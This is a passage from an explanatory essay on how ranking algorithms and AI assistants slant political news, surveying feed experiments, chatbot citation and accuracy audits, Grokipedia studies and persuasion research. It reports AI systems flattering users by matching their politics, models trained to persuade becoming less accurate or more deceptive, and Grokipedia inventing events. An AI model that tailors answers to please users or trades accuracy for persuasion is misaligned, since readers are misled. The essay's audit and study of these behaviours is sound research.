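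The researchers first collected reactions to a set of posts. In spring 2023 they showed 497 Americans 72 short posts, 12 on each of six topics, half arguing for a claim and half against it. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were forecasts for July 2023, so nobody could look up the answers: that the S&P 500 share index would end the month lower than it had ended January, that the month would be the hottest July on record, and that President Biden's approval rating would be above 44 per cent at the end of the month. Only the forecast about the heat came true.

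Participants could upvote or downvote each post, or pass. They had a 57 per cent chance of upvoting a post on their own side of the question and a 24 per cent chance of upvoting one on the other side. Posts that were more toxic drew more votes overall.

The researchers then recruited 995 other people, half of them liberal. Each person rated every claim from 0 to 100, read three posts about it, and rated it again. One of five rules, assigned at random, determined which posts they read:

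- **Random:** any three of the 12 posts.
- **Plain engagement:** the three posts with the most votes, whether up or down.
- **Personalised engagement:** the three posts with the most upvotes from the reader's own political side.
- **Bridging:** the three posts with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes.
- **Accuracy-seeking** (the researchers call it "intelligence-based"): for a liberal, the posts with the most conservative upvotes and liberal passes combined, and the reverse for a conservative. This was meant to show people good arguments that their own side tends to ignore.

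Burton and colleagues scored each person's forecast by squaring its distance from the truth, which is 100 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. They scored the group's average forecast the same way. Suppose two people put the chance of a record July at 90 and 50, and the record is set. Their errors are 100 and 2,500, or 1,300 on average. Their average forecast of 70 has an error of 900. The difference of 400 is the variance, which measures how far apart the two forecasts are. A feed that brought both people to 70 would cut the average individual error to 900 without making the group's forecast more accurate, so the group's error is the better test of whether a feed informs people or just makes them agree.

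The researchers drew 10,000 groups of 100 people from the readers of each feed and calculated how often a group with one feed did better than a group with another. The table gives the results for the accuracy-seeking feed on the three forecasts, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

| Accuracy-seeking feed compared with | Group error: did better | Individual error: did better |
|---|---|---|
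| Random | 67% | 80% |
| Personalised engagement | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging | 57% | 59% |
| Plain engagement | 17% | 25% |

The accuracy-seeking feed beat every rule except plain engagement, which easily beat it. The University of Copenhagen press release *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* reports that the feed improved accuracy compared with "both random and engagement-based ranking", but the claim about engagement is true only of the personalised version. On the opinion topics, bridging produced more consensus than personalised engagement 65 per cent of the time, but beat each of the other three rules less than 40 per cent of the time.

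Burton and colleagues found that the personalised engagement feed led to the least accurate and most polarized beliefs, even though participants rated its posts the most insightful and upvoted them the most. It may not have been much worse than random posts for accuracy, though, because the accuracy-seeking feed beat random posts by a wider margin than random posts beat it. Participants rated the plain engagement feed the least civil and most emotional, but it did best on the forecasts. The experiment doesn't explain why, but plain engagement may have shown both sides the same disputed posts, including some that challenged each reader.

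The personalised feed, by contrast, showed liberals what liberals had upvoted and conservatives what conservatives had upvoted. It worked like a biased curator that always shared the reader's slant, did not declare a position and did not filter for truth. Its poor results may therefore be due as much to one-sidedness as to ranking by engagement. Real feeds combine features of both versions. X, for example, personalises its predictions but also counts angry replies.

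The win rates also make the effects look larger than they are. Averaging over 100 people cancels out most individual variation, so a small difference per person can produce a high win rate. If the three forecasts had behaved alike, a win rate of 80 per cent would correspond to less than a tenth of a standard deviation between individuals. Two sets of 200 people, about the number who read each feed, could easily differ by that much on one topic by chance. Burton and colleagues did not test these comparisons for significance because they could have made any result look significant by drawing more groups.

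The results also varied greatly between topics, and the experiment used only three forecasts. A feed full of gloomy posts about the economy would have scored badly only because share prices rose. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026), from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, quotes Lorenz-Spreen calling the rules "highly simplified versions" of real ones. The findings are only suggestive, but the experiment is a good template for comparing the two kinds of curator, since a later team could add an openly partisan feed to the five.

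### Six months on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on real feeds during the 2024 American election campaign. They chose three through a competition among researchers and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension intercepted the posts that Facebook, Reddit and X sent to each participant's computer and passed them to the study's server, which could reorder, remove or add posts. The control group's posts went through the same server with the same delay but came back unchanged.

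Two of the rankings only reordered posts and comments. One moved up those that Google's classifiers scored highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The other also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content. A third ranking replaced the most political fifth of each feed with posts that challenged stereotypes, such as a report that Texas produced more solar energy than California. Some of these posts took a position the reader did not share but came from a source she usually agreed with, much like the unexpected warning from an ally in Calvert's model. A fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. The fifth ranking added news.

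The table shows each ranking's effect in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a result that is significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Ranking | Affective polarization | News knowledge | Reported experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive posts up | −0.015 | +0.041 | −0.025 |
| Constructive posts up, toxic posts down | −0.042* | −0.028 | −0.016 |
| Posts that challenge stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.019 | −0.064* |
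| Posts both parties would value | −0.011 | −0.019 | −0.010 |
| Added news | −0.044* | −0.089 | −0.068* |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.024 | −0.038* |

Affective polarization fell slightly, by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, from an average of about 40. Stray and colleagues point out that this would undo about two and a half years of the long-term rise in the United States. About half of the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own side.

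Each survey tested knowledge by showing five recent headlines and asking which events had happened. The researchers had made two or three of the headlines false, such as "Harris vows to ban fracking as president." Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on knowledge from any ranking, but they measured it about a quarter as precisely as polarization. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.11 standard deviations to a rise of 0.07, and the study would not have detected a gain as large as the fall in polarization.

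The average may also obscure a loss among participants who were not Democrats. The new rankings lowered their news knowledge by 0.147 standard deviations, a statistically significant drop, while Democrats' scores rose slightly. This comparison is less reliable than the overall one because it seems to assume that both groups' scores would otherwise have changed in the same way between surveys, and each survey used new headlines. Still, a loss confined to one side would matter to anyone who considers these rankings politically neutral.

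### The feed with added news

The ranking that added news is the closest of the five to a truth-tracking curator, and the only one the researchers designed mainly to increase knowledge. The added posts came from 95 outlets that two ratings firms, NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, both listed as highly reliable. A quarter of the posts came from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. News could make up at most 15 per cent of what a person saw in a day, and the program removed nothing to make room for it.

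This feed produced the largest fall in polarization. Its estimated effect on news knowledge was negative but not statistically significant. Participants also reported worse experiences on the platforms, perhaps because news during an election campaign was often upsetting.

The news may not have taught people more partly because the program matched it to the posts each person had already seen. Someone whose feed was mostly about basketball would have received basketball news, but the quiz was about politics. People who scroll past a headline may also remember little of it. The participants were regular social media users in the last weeks of a presidential campaign, so they had probably heard the main stories elsewhere. The people in the 2018 home-page experiment, by contrast, had been reading very little news.

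The feed is also only partial evidence about a curator with an editorial slant, because its outlets balanced one another. In an earlier experiment that Stray and colleagues cite, Ro'ee Levy asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other side of politics, and affective polarization fell by 0.03 standard deviations, close to the 0.044 for this feed. An openly slanted outlet can evidently reduce hostility in readers who don't share its slant, at least when they agree to follow it.

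All these effects come from limited exposure, since the extension worked only on desktop computers, where participants spent under nine minutes a day on the three platforms combined. In the sample, 62 per cent were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey. The researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups.

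They expect larger effects if a platform made such changes for everyone, because people would share less hostile material and creators would adapt to the new rules. Germano and his co-authors made the same point about Facebook's feed, but nobody has tested it with these rankings.

### Turning hostility up and down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues studied hostile political posts in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025). In the summer of 2024, they used a browser extension to change the X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up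 about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

After three days without changes, the researchers altered the feeds for a week. They ran two experiments, each with its own control group. In one they moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure by 91 per cent. In the other they added hostile posts that matched the reader's politics, which raised exposure by 23 per cent.

Participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95 per cent ranges of 0.2 to 4.1 degrees and 0.2 to 4.8 degrees. In short surveys inside the feed, anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 among participants who saw fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 among those who saw more. A survey after the week ended found no effect on emotions in either experiment, so the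 changes in anger were probably short-lived.

Three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience, so they were probably not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Moving hostile posts up or down did not significantly change how long people stayed or how much they shared. Piccardi and colleagues did not report whether participants ended up with more accurate beliefs about any political question.

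William Brady and colleagues ran a longer experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, and published it in *Nature* in 2026. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, they randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The first was chronological, and the second maximized engagement and was modelled on the feeds of X and Meta. The third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of people who post extremely often and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

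The engagement feed contained roughly 37 per cent more moral outrage than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80 per cent more after it. The diversified feed contained less outrage and fewer toxic posts than the engagement feed in both periods. The large increase in outrage on the engagement feed is consistent with the audit of Twitter by Milli and colleagues, but here the researchers built the algorithm themselves, so hidden platform rules cannot explain it.

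Brady and colleagues also found that people with the engagement feed overestimated how much the users around them disliked the other party, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). They also underestimated how much their network tolerated toxic posts, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Brady suggests that people saw others objecting to toxic posts and assumed the objections were typical. The diversified feed made these judgements more accurate.

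The engagement feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. According to published notes on the paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, only 13.6 per cent of participants ever reacted to toxic content, and the most active 5 per cent accounted for three-quarters of those reactions. An engagement maximizer can therefore fill many people's feeds with material that only a few react to.

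After the election, people with the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed. In the experiment by Burton and colleagues, people preferred the posts their own side had upvoted. These results are compatible, since someone can find individual posts insightful and still tire of a platform full of conflict. Bluesky's users lean left, and its feeds in late 2024 may not represent those of a larger network.

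### Less hostile is not the same as more accurate

The table compares what the four teams measured.

| Experiment | Exposure | Hostility | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burton and colleagues | 18 posts in one sitting | Not measured; consensus on opinion topics depended on the rule | Depended on the rule and the topic |
| Stray and colleagues | Up to five months of changed feeds, on desktop computers | Affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations | No detectable change in news knowledge |
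| Brady and colleagues | Eight weeks | Users of the engagement feed thought others more hostile | Users of the engagement feed misjudged other users; no news quiz |
| Piccardi and colleagues | One week | Warmth towards the other party moved by 2 to 2.5 degrees | Not reported |

The experiments give little reason to think that calmer feeds are also more accurate. The feed that added reliable news reduced hostility without measurably improving knowledge. The plain engagement feed was uncivil but did best on the forecasts. In the 2020 experiment, Facebook's chronological feed was more civil but less trustworthy.

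A post's tone and its truth are different properties, so a feed can make readers less hostile without making them better informed. An angry post may accurately report that a politician has threatened an opponent, and it could count as hostile under the rules of Piccardi and colleagues if it also attacked his party. A calm post may falsely claim that both parties have agreed to abolish the FAA. Moving the angry post down and the calm one up would make a reader feel warmer towards the other party but leave her less well informed.

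These experiments therefore provide only limited evidence about which curator damages beliefs less. They show that engagement ranking increases hostile content and that other rules can reduce it with little apparent loss of engagement. On X, the alternative rankings tested by Stray and colleagues even raised the time people spent by about 20 seconds a day. But researchers tested beliefs about the subjects of the posts only on the model platform, and there the answer depended on how they defined engagement.

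### Is a chosen goal just another bias?

Someone has to choose the value that replaces engagement, and critics can object that the new ranking only swaps one bias for another. On Thomas Kelly's account of bias, a feed built to reduce hostility is biased against angry posts, including justified ones.

The details of the rankings support the objection. When Stray and colleagues looked for posts that challenged stereotypes, they left out those that a language model scored as too pessimistic, too outraged or too far to either side. The pessimism filter might have excluded an accurate warning that the FAA's copper wires would cause more failures. Brady told Kellogg Insight that his team was not making "any kind of top-down decision about content itself", only reducing the influence of extreme users. Yet Northwestern University says the feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear, which requires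 someone to decide what counts as toxic.

A more serious problem with bridging is that it can penalise truths that one side rejects. In the ranking that looked for posts both parties would value, a language model scored each post from 1 to 5 for Republicans and for Democrats, and a post needed at least 3 from both. An accurate post explaining that voting machines did not switch votes in 2020 would be rejected if it scored 5 for Democrats and 2 for Republicans, while a pleasant falsehood with 4 from each would be accepted. Burton and colleagues make a similar point about sea-level forecasts. The sea will either rise by more than a given amount or it won't, so agreement on the wrong answer is worth little.

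One reply is that an engagement maximizer also reflects people's choices. Someone at X decided that a reply should count ten times as much as a like. The psychologist Tom Stafford argues in *Another algorithm is possible* that nothing about how these platforms work is inevitable. This means the maximizer isn't a neutral default, but it doesn't show that any other goal is better.

A stronger reply is that outsiders can inspect a stated goal and argue with it. Stray and colleagues published the weights, the shares of left, moderate and right-leaning outlets, and the full instructions to one of the language models, so a conservative who thinks NewsGuard's ratings are unfair knows what to object to.

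Inspection also has to cover how a program carries out its goal. Stray and colleagues dropped a classifier for "nuance" after finding that it mostly detected long comments. They did not systematically check the language model that predicted what each party would value. The added news came from a balanced set of outlets, but the program picked posts similar to those a person had already seen, without trying to keep the balance. Someone with a very conservative feed may therefore have received mostly right-leaning news. This possibility is mentioned only in the paper's supplement, which few users will look for.

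X has also published its weights, so openness alone does not distinguish a feed ranked by a chosen goal from one ranked by engagement. But a reader can predict more from the rules for the added news. She can tell in advance which outlets are eligible and that none is known for publishing false stories. From X's weights, she can learn how much a reply counts, but not which posts will benefit, because that depends on how other people react.

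## What changes when the curator with a line is an AI?

An AI assistant does all of an editor's job and some of a reporter's. Suppose a reader asks an assistant why the planes stopped flying on 13 November. It turns her question into web searches, picks a few of the results, and writes a summary in its own words, usually with links. If she asks a follow-up question, it searches again or answers from what it learned in training. A ranked feed leaves the wording to whoever wrote each post, but an assistant can slant the wording as well as the selection, and it can introduce mistakes that none of its sources made.

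*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes several stages at which a line can enter. The developer first trains a model to predict the next word in huge collections of text, and any lean in that text can carry over. It then trains the model on examples of questions with good answers, and has people rank several answers to the same prompt so that the model learns to write the kind they prefer. The raters follow the developer's guide, which has to settle which political questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion. Finally, the developer adds a system prompt, which is a set of written instructions the model reads before each conversation, and filters that block or change some answers. An assistant that searches the web also has to choose its sources. Developers disclose only part of this process, so an outsider who finds a slant usually can't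 tell which stage produced it.

People also tend to rank answers that agree with them higher, so models learn to agree, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A rating measures a person's reaction, much as a "like" does, so an assistant trained on ratings is partly an engagement maximizer, whatever line its developer wants it to take. The language models that El and Zou trained to win over audiences became more deceptive under similar pressure.

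### Partisan sources without their labels

Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the ratings company NewsGuard tested whether chatbots relied on partisan websites made to look like local newspapers. Its analysts published the results in Politico on 25 September. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), the analysts asked seven chatbots election questions involving twelve such sites, six on each side. Of the 168 answers, 48.2 per cent cited at least one of the sites, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

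Two of the publications covered Alaska's Senate race. The Alaska Independent belongs to American Independent Media, and the Alaska Navigator belongs to One Nation, which is aligned with the Republicans. Readers can't tell this from either publication's name. In 7.7 per cent of the answers, a partisan site was the only source the chatbot named in its text, although links to other sources sometimes followed.

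The rates ranged from 29.2 per cent for Grok to 70.8 per cent for ChatGPT, with Claude at 50 per cent. Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so one answer changes a chatbot's rate by about four percentage points, and the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 per cent of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 per cent. These add up to 48.2 per cent, which implies that no answer cited sites from both sides.

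NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. A chatbot with no political aim can pick up a lean from whoever publishes the most, just as an engagement-ranked feed picks one up from whoever reacts the most. Readers also lack the information to correct for this lean, because someone who reads a summary of the Alaska Navigator's article doesn't know that she is hearing from One Nation.

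NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. The questions also involved sites that the analysts had already picked out, so the rate for ordinary election questions may well be lower. NewsGuard counted citations rather than errors, and a partisan site can report a candidate's vote accurately.

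Some products seem to avoid promoting sites that pose as local news. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported for NPR that ChatGPT's answers were drawing on such sites, which were of unknown origin and targeted key House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

### How often are the answers right?

NewsGuard's other test of the year was more encouraging. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes how NPR and NewsGuard wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. One question was neutral ("did this happen?") and the other assumed the story was true. In mid-July they put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled,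 every chatbot rejected the premise.

To count as a debunking, an answer had to challenge the falsehood at the start, analyse it accurately somewhere in the body, and reach the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots did this about three-quarters of the time. For comparison, NPR looked at the first page of results from four search engines and counted a page as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. This standard is generous to search engines, since a page passes with a single sound link and the user may click on a different one. Even so, the chatbots left false stories wholly unchallenged less often than the search engines did.

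The AI summaries above search results did worse than either. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers still gave useful context.

Some answers fell in between. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. A network of pro-Russian sites had circulated a video impersonating the magazine. Only in the sixth paragraph of its answer did Meta AI add that it could find no official confirmation.

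All 30 questions concerned false stories, so a chatbot that denied every story would have scored perfectly. The test measures only half of the truth-tracking ratio, and a fair estimate of the whole would need an equal number of surprising true stories. Fact-checkers had also already examined these falsehoods. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher who has run similar audits, found that chatbots make more mistakes where there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

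Broader tests have given worse results. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by Forum AI, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers on elections contained at least one factual error. This figure can't be compared directly with NPR's, because longer answers have more chances to contain an error and a wrong date counts the same as an invented scandal. Links are also an imperfect check. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, whose work NPR cites, found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine of the claims in Google's summaries. Most of those claims lacked a citation, and few were fabricated.

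On the whole, the chatbots of 2026 look like truth-tracking curators on well-documented falsehoods and unreliable ones on the details of a current campaign.

### Grok and Grokipedia

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), is the clearest case of an AI curator that people associate with its owner's views. xAI's position is that Grok has no line. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on auditing models for ideological bias, reproduces the system prompt that xAI gave Grok 4. Under this prompt, if a user tries to force a partisan answer to a subjective political question, Grok may ignore the user's restriction and "pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint".

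In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. Musk had called Wikipedia, which volunteers write and edit, an "extension of legacy media propaganda", and promised that Grokipedia would aim for "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth".

*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared almost all of Grokipedia's first 885,000 articles with the Wikipedia versions. More than half carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia, and these were very similar to the originals. The rest differed more and cited worse sources. The table shows how the two encyclopedias use sources that Wikipedia's editors have classified.

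| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, and Wikipedia cited neither. Grokipedia's articles contain about twice as many citations as Wikipedia's, which explains some of the gap in the last row but not the gaps in the other two. Wikipedia's editors drew up the classification, and Triedman works part-time for a branch of the foundation that runs Wikipedia, so a sceptic could suspect that the classification favours Wikipedia. But outside ratings of websites showed the same pattern. Grokipedia also relied more on academic and government sources, and the worst sites made up a tiny share of its citations.

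*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) measured slant by having four language models rate the articles on 1,394 members of governments around the world, from strongly biased against the person to strongly biased in favour. The models judged 39 per cent of the Grokipedia articles biased, compared with 29.7 per cent of the Wikipedia ones. Grokipedia tended to favour politicians from economically right-wing parties, and Wikipedia those from socially liberal ones. Even Grok, one of the four models, rated Grokipedia slightly less neutral than Wikipedia. The models disagreed widely about how much bias there was, with Claude rating a quarter of all the articles neutral and the Chinese model DeepSeek 87 per cent. The researchers did not check the ratings against human ones.

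Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, found a more complicated pattern in the biographies of 1,614 American politicians. They used a program that estimates from each sentence how likely its author is to support conservatives or liberals. About nine in ten of the Republicans' biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, but only about half of the Democrats' did. Where Wikipedia reports that Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio signed a law against most abortions, Grokipedia begins the sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate".

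Voting records explain the difference. For politicians who had served in Congress, the researchers used a standard score that runs from about −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative, and fitted a line:

shift to the right on Grokipedia = 0.067 + 0.227 × score

In units of probability, a Republican at 0.5 moves 0.18 to the right, a Democrat at −0.3 hardly moves, and one at −0.6 moves 0.07 to the left. Grokipedia therefore leans right on average, but it mostly exaggerates each politician's existing leaning, perhaps because the model writes about people the way their supporters would. It showed no detectable extra favour to Republicans in races where Musk's political fund had spent money. The program can't distinguish taking a politician's side from describing their positions at length, so some of the apparent exaggeration may be accurate description.

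If the pattern is real, a reader who knows only that Musk owns Grokipedia will correct for it badly. She would discount the praise in every biography of a conservative, which is roughly right, but she would also assume that the page on a very liberal senator was too harsh when it was probably too kind.

Charlie Savage, a New York Times reporter, found that Grokipedia's entry about him described reporting, criticism and a response that he says never happened. Savage (2026) recounts in *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* that Grok justified removing the passage partly by citing his own blog post denying it, which it treated as reliable because it came from the subject of the article. That reasoning led to the right result here, but a politician could use it to get a true story removed.

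Corrections then stopped. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, found no decision on any suggested edit after about 24 April, and 13,002 suggestions were waiting by the summer. Grokipedia's page on SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, still didn't mention its stock market flotation in June. An apparent mass rewrite in March had also caused the public log to show some accepted edits as rejected. By March, other AI systems, most often ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times and Wikipedia about 25 million times.

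### The companies' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a way of measuring political even-handedness. OpenAI wrote roughly 500 prompts, ranging from loaded questions on one side to loaded questions on the other, and grades the answers for signs of bias. In October 2025 it estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of bias.

Anthropic's test, published a month later, uses pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing from opposite sides, such as an essay defending a policy and one attacking it. A model scores well if it helps equally with both. Grok 4 scored 96 per cent, Anthropic's best model scored just below that, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 per cent. Anthropic deserves credit for a test that didn't put its own product first, but it still chose the questions and used a language model to do the grading.

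Neither test would detect a model that treats people differently according to their politics, because each prompt stands alone. Timoneda tested for this by running 7,500 scripted conversations with models from six developers. In each, an invented user mentioned a political identity in small talk, asked a question, and pressed twice for a direct answer.

On abortion, OpenAI's GPT took a position with every user and matched it to the user's own. Google's Gemma refused to take a position with any user. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 per cent of the time and almost never answered anyone else, but it did not adjust its views to suit them. Grok agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. It did the same on gun control, which the users had not previously mentioned. On climate change and Nazism, which Timoneda regarded as settled questions, five of the six systems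 gave every user the same answer, and Grok conceded the most to people sceptical about climate change.

So Grok can look nearly even-handed in one test and lopsided in another, although the difference may also be due to the version, since Timoneda tested Grok 4.3. He found that Grok 4.3 no longer accommodated liberals on abortion, as Grok 3 had, but still accommodated conservatives.

These conversations were about opinions, so they don't show that the assistants select different news for different people. Users also rarely press a chatbot three times for its view on abortion. But an assistant that agrees with whoever is asking is slanted for each reader and looks balanced on average, like the personalised feed that left people with the least accurate beliefs in the experiment by Burton and colleagues.

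### Do users notice the line?

In 2025 Jillian Fisher and colleagues had 299 Democrats and Republicans work with a chatbot that the researchers had secretly made liberal, conservative or neutral. The participants gave opinions on little-known political topics and divided up a city's budget. They moved towards the chatbot's politics in both tasks, even when it leaned away from their own party. On average, then, they didn't fully correct for its slant. Those who said they knew more about AI moved somewhat less.

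An AI curator's slant may be hard to notice. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) cites an experiment in which people correctly identified the party a language model was pretending to support only 46 per cent of the time.

Telling people about a bias does affect them, and not always for the better. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans who held a view that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's sources, and saw its company's chief executive pictured with a politician from that party.

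Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28 per cent less, with one. The share of people who completely changed their minds fell from 34 per cent without the warning to 22 per cent with it. Warned participants wrote more and argued more, but were less willing to use AI again to test their opinions.

The warning made people resist something that was probably true, as Republicans might resist an accurate article in the Washington Post, but almost three-quarters of the effect remained. No other experiment has come as close to testing a truthful assistant with a known line that the reader dislikes, and the assistant still corrected more misconceptions than it would have by staying silent. But participants couldn't choose their assistant. Outside an experiment, many of them might have gone to one that agreed with them.

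An assistant could also hide the political line of its sources. Feroz and Kunst asked language models to rewrite opinion headlines from MSNBC. In their first experiment, the model replaced emotive words with milder ones, and 179 Republicans trusted the results no more than the originals. In the second, it also reframed the issue. Conservatives then found the headlines more trustworthy and more complete, and were more willing to consider the argument. Liberals did not mind the change. When the researchers had six models simulate conservative readers, the models wrongly predicted that milder wording alone would succeed.

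This would help readers who dismiss true reports because of their tone. But the participants rated how complete a headline seemed, and a headline can seem more complete without including any more of the other side's case. Loaded language is at least a sign that the writer has a side. If an assistant removes it without changing what the report includes, readers have less reason to suspect that something was left out. Rewriting can also introduce factual errors, and Feroz and Kunst cite earlier work in which chatbots often did so while removing bias.

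Developers who wanted to promote a line would also have reason to train their models for persuasion. In three experiments published in Science in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Special training increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27 per cent. The models persuaded people largely by supplying a lot of information quickly. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also tended to make the claims less accurate.

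This is a serious problem for the idea of a biased but truth-tracking AI. A newspaper with a line can keep its reporters' facts straight and leave persuasion to the opinion page, but in these models the same training that increased persuasiveness reduced accuracy. The researchers had optimised the models to change minds, though, so it doesn't follow that an assistant with a settled view on privatisation and no training in persuasion would become less accurate.

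### One editor for millions of readers

A newspaper with a strong line reaches its own readers, and papers with other lines reach theirs. But hundreds of millions of people use the same few AI assistants, so if an assistant is wrong, everyone who asks it gets the same mistake at about the same time.

Suppose nine newspapers each get a fifth of disputed stories wrong, and make their mistakes independently. At least five of them will be wrong about the same story only 2 per cent of the time. If one assistant with the same error rate replaced all nine, the whole public would be misled on 20 per cent of disputed stories. Someone who had read only one paper would be no worse off, but there would be no other papers to contradict the assistant. Real newspapers copy from each other and from the same agencies, so the true difference is smaller.

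An AI's line is also harder to learn than a newspaper's because it can change overnight and because its answers are private. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, after what xAI said was an unauthorised change to its instructions. An owner could make a less conspicuous change in the same way, and Timoneda points out that no outside body checks the political content of these systems. A critic can buy a newspaper and see what its readers saw, but she can't read the summary an assistant wrote for her neighbour.

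People who rely on AI also see fewer competing views. Brookings notes in *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* that people click on fewer links when a search gives them an AI summary. On X, the arrival of chatbots that check claims on request coincided with less use of Community Notes, which users write to correct posts, according to preliminary work cited in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026). Switching to another assistant may not bring a different view. In one study that Timoneda cites, 25 of 26 models gave answers to a political questionnaire that placed them in the same left-libertarian quadrant, though another study found that most models voted like moderates on real Swiss referendums.

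Much of this also applies to an engagement maximizer. X's feed reaches millions of people, differs for each of them, and changes whenever the company adjusts a ranking weight. These points therefore count against the AI assistant much less when the alternative is a ranked feed than when it is a range of newspapers. The remaining difference is that a feed passes on mistakes from many authors, who may contradict one another, while an assistant writes everything in one confident voice.

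Most people don't depend on that voice yet, either. In a Pew Research Center survey from February 2026, which Novaknown cites, 13 per cent of American adults said they got news from chatbots. Users can also bring an assistant into a conversation that already includes other voices. *Fact-check?* (2026) describes how people on X ask Grok whether a post is true and get a public reply under it. In one study it summarises, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9 per cent of 188 posts, almost as often as the professionals agreed with one another (59.3 per cent).

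An advantage of central control is that a company can correct an error for everybody at once. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions that Bing had failed, those questions no longer produced an AI summary, but the change may have done nothing for questions NPR hadn't asked.

The strongest reply to the worry about scale is that outsiders can test an AI more thoroughly than they can test a newspaper. They can ask an assistant to cover the same story 1,000 times for readers with different politics, which no editor would do. This mainly takes computing and patience. Larger audits are also far more precise. If a chatbot gets 25 per cent of 24 answers wrong, its true error rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 42 per cent. With 2,000 answers, the range narrows to about 23 to 27 per cent.

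Such an audit could also measure omission, which newspaper readers can hardly detect. An auditor who knew about the contractor's faulty update could ask the free-market assistant 1,000 times why the flights stopped and count how many answers mentioned the contractor. She could then ask about a failure in a publicly run service and check whether the answers left out the cause as often. She would still have to know which facts to look for, and she would have to repeat the test after each release. Any company that knew her questions in advance could prepare for them.

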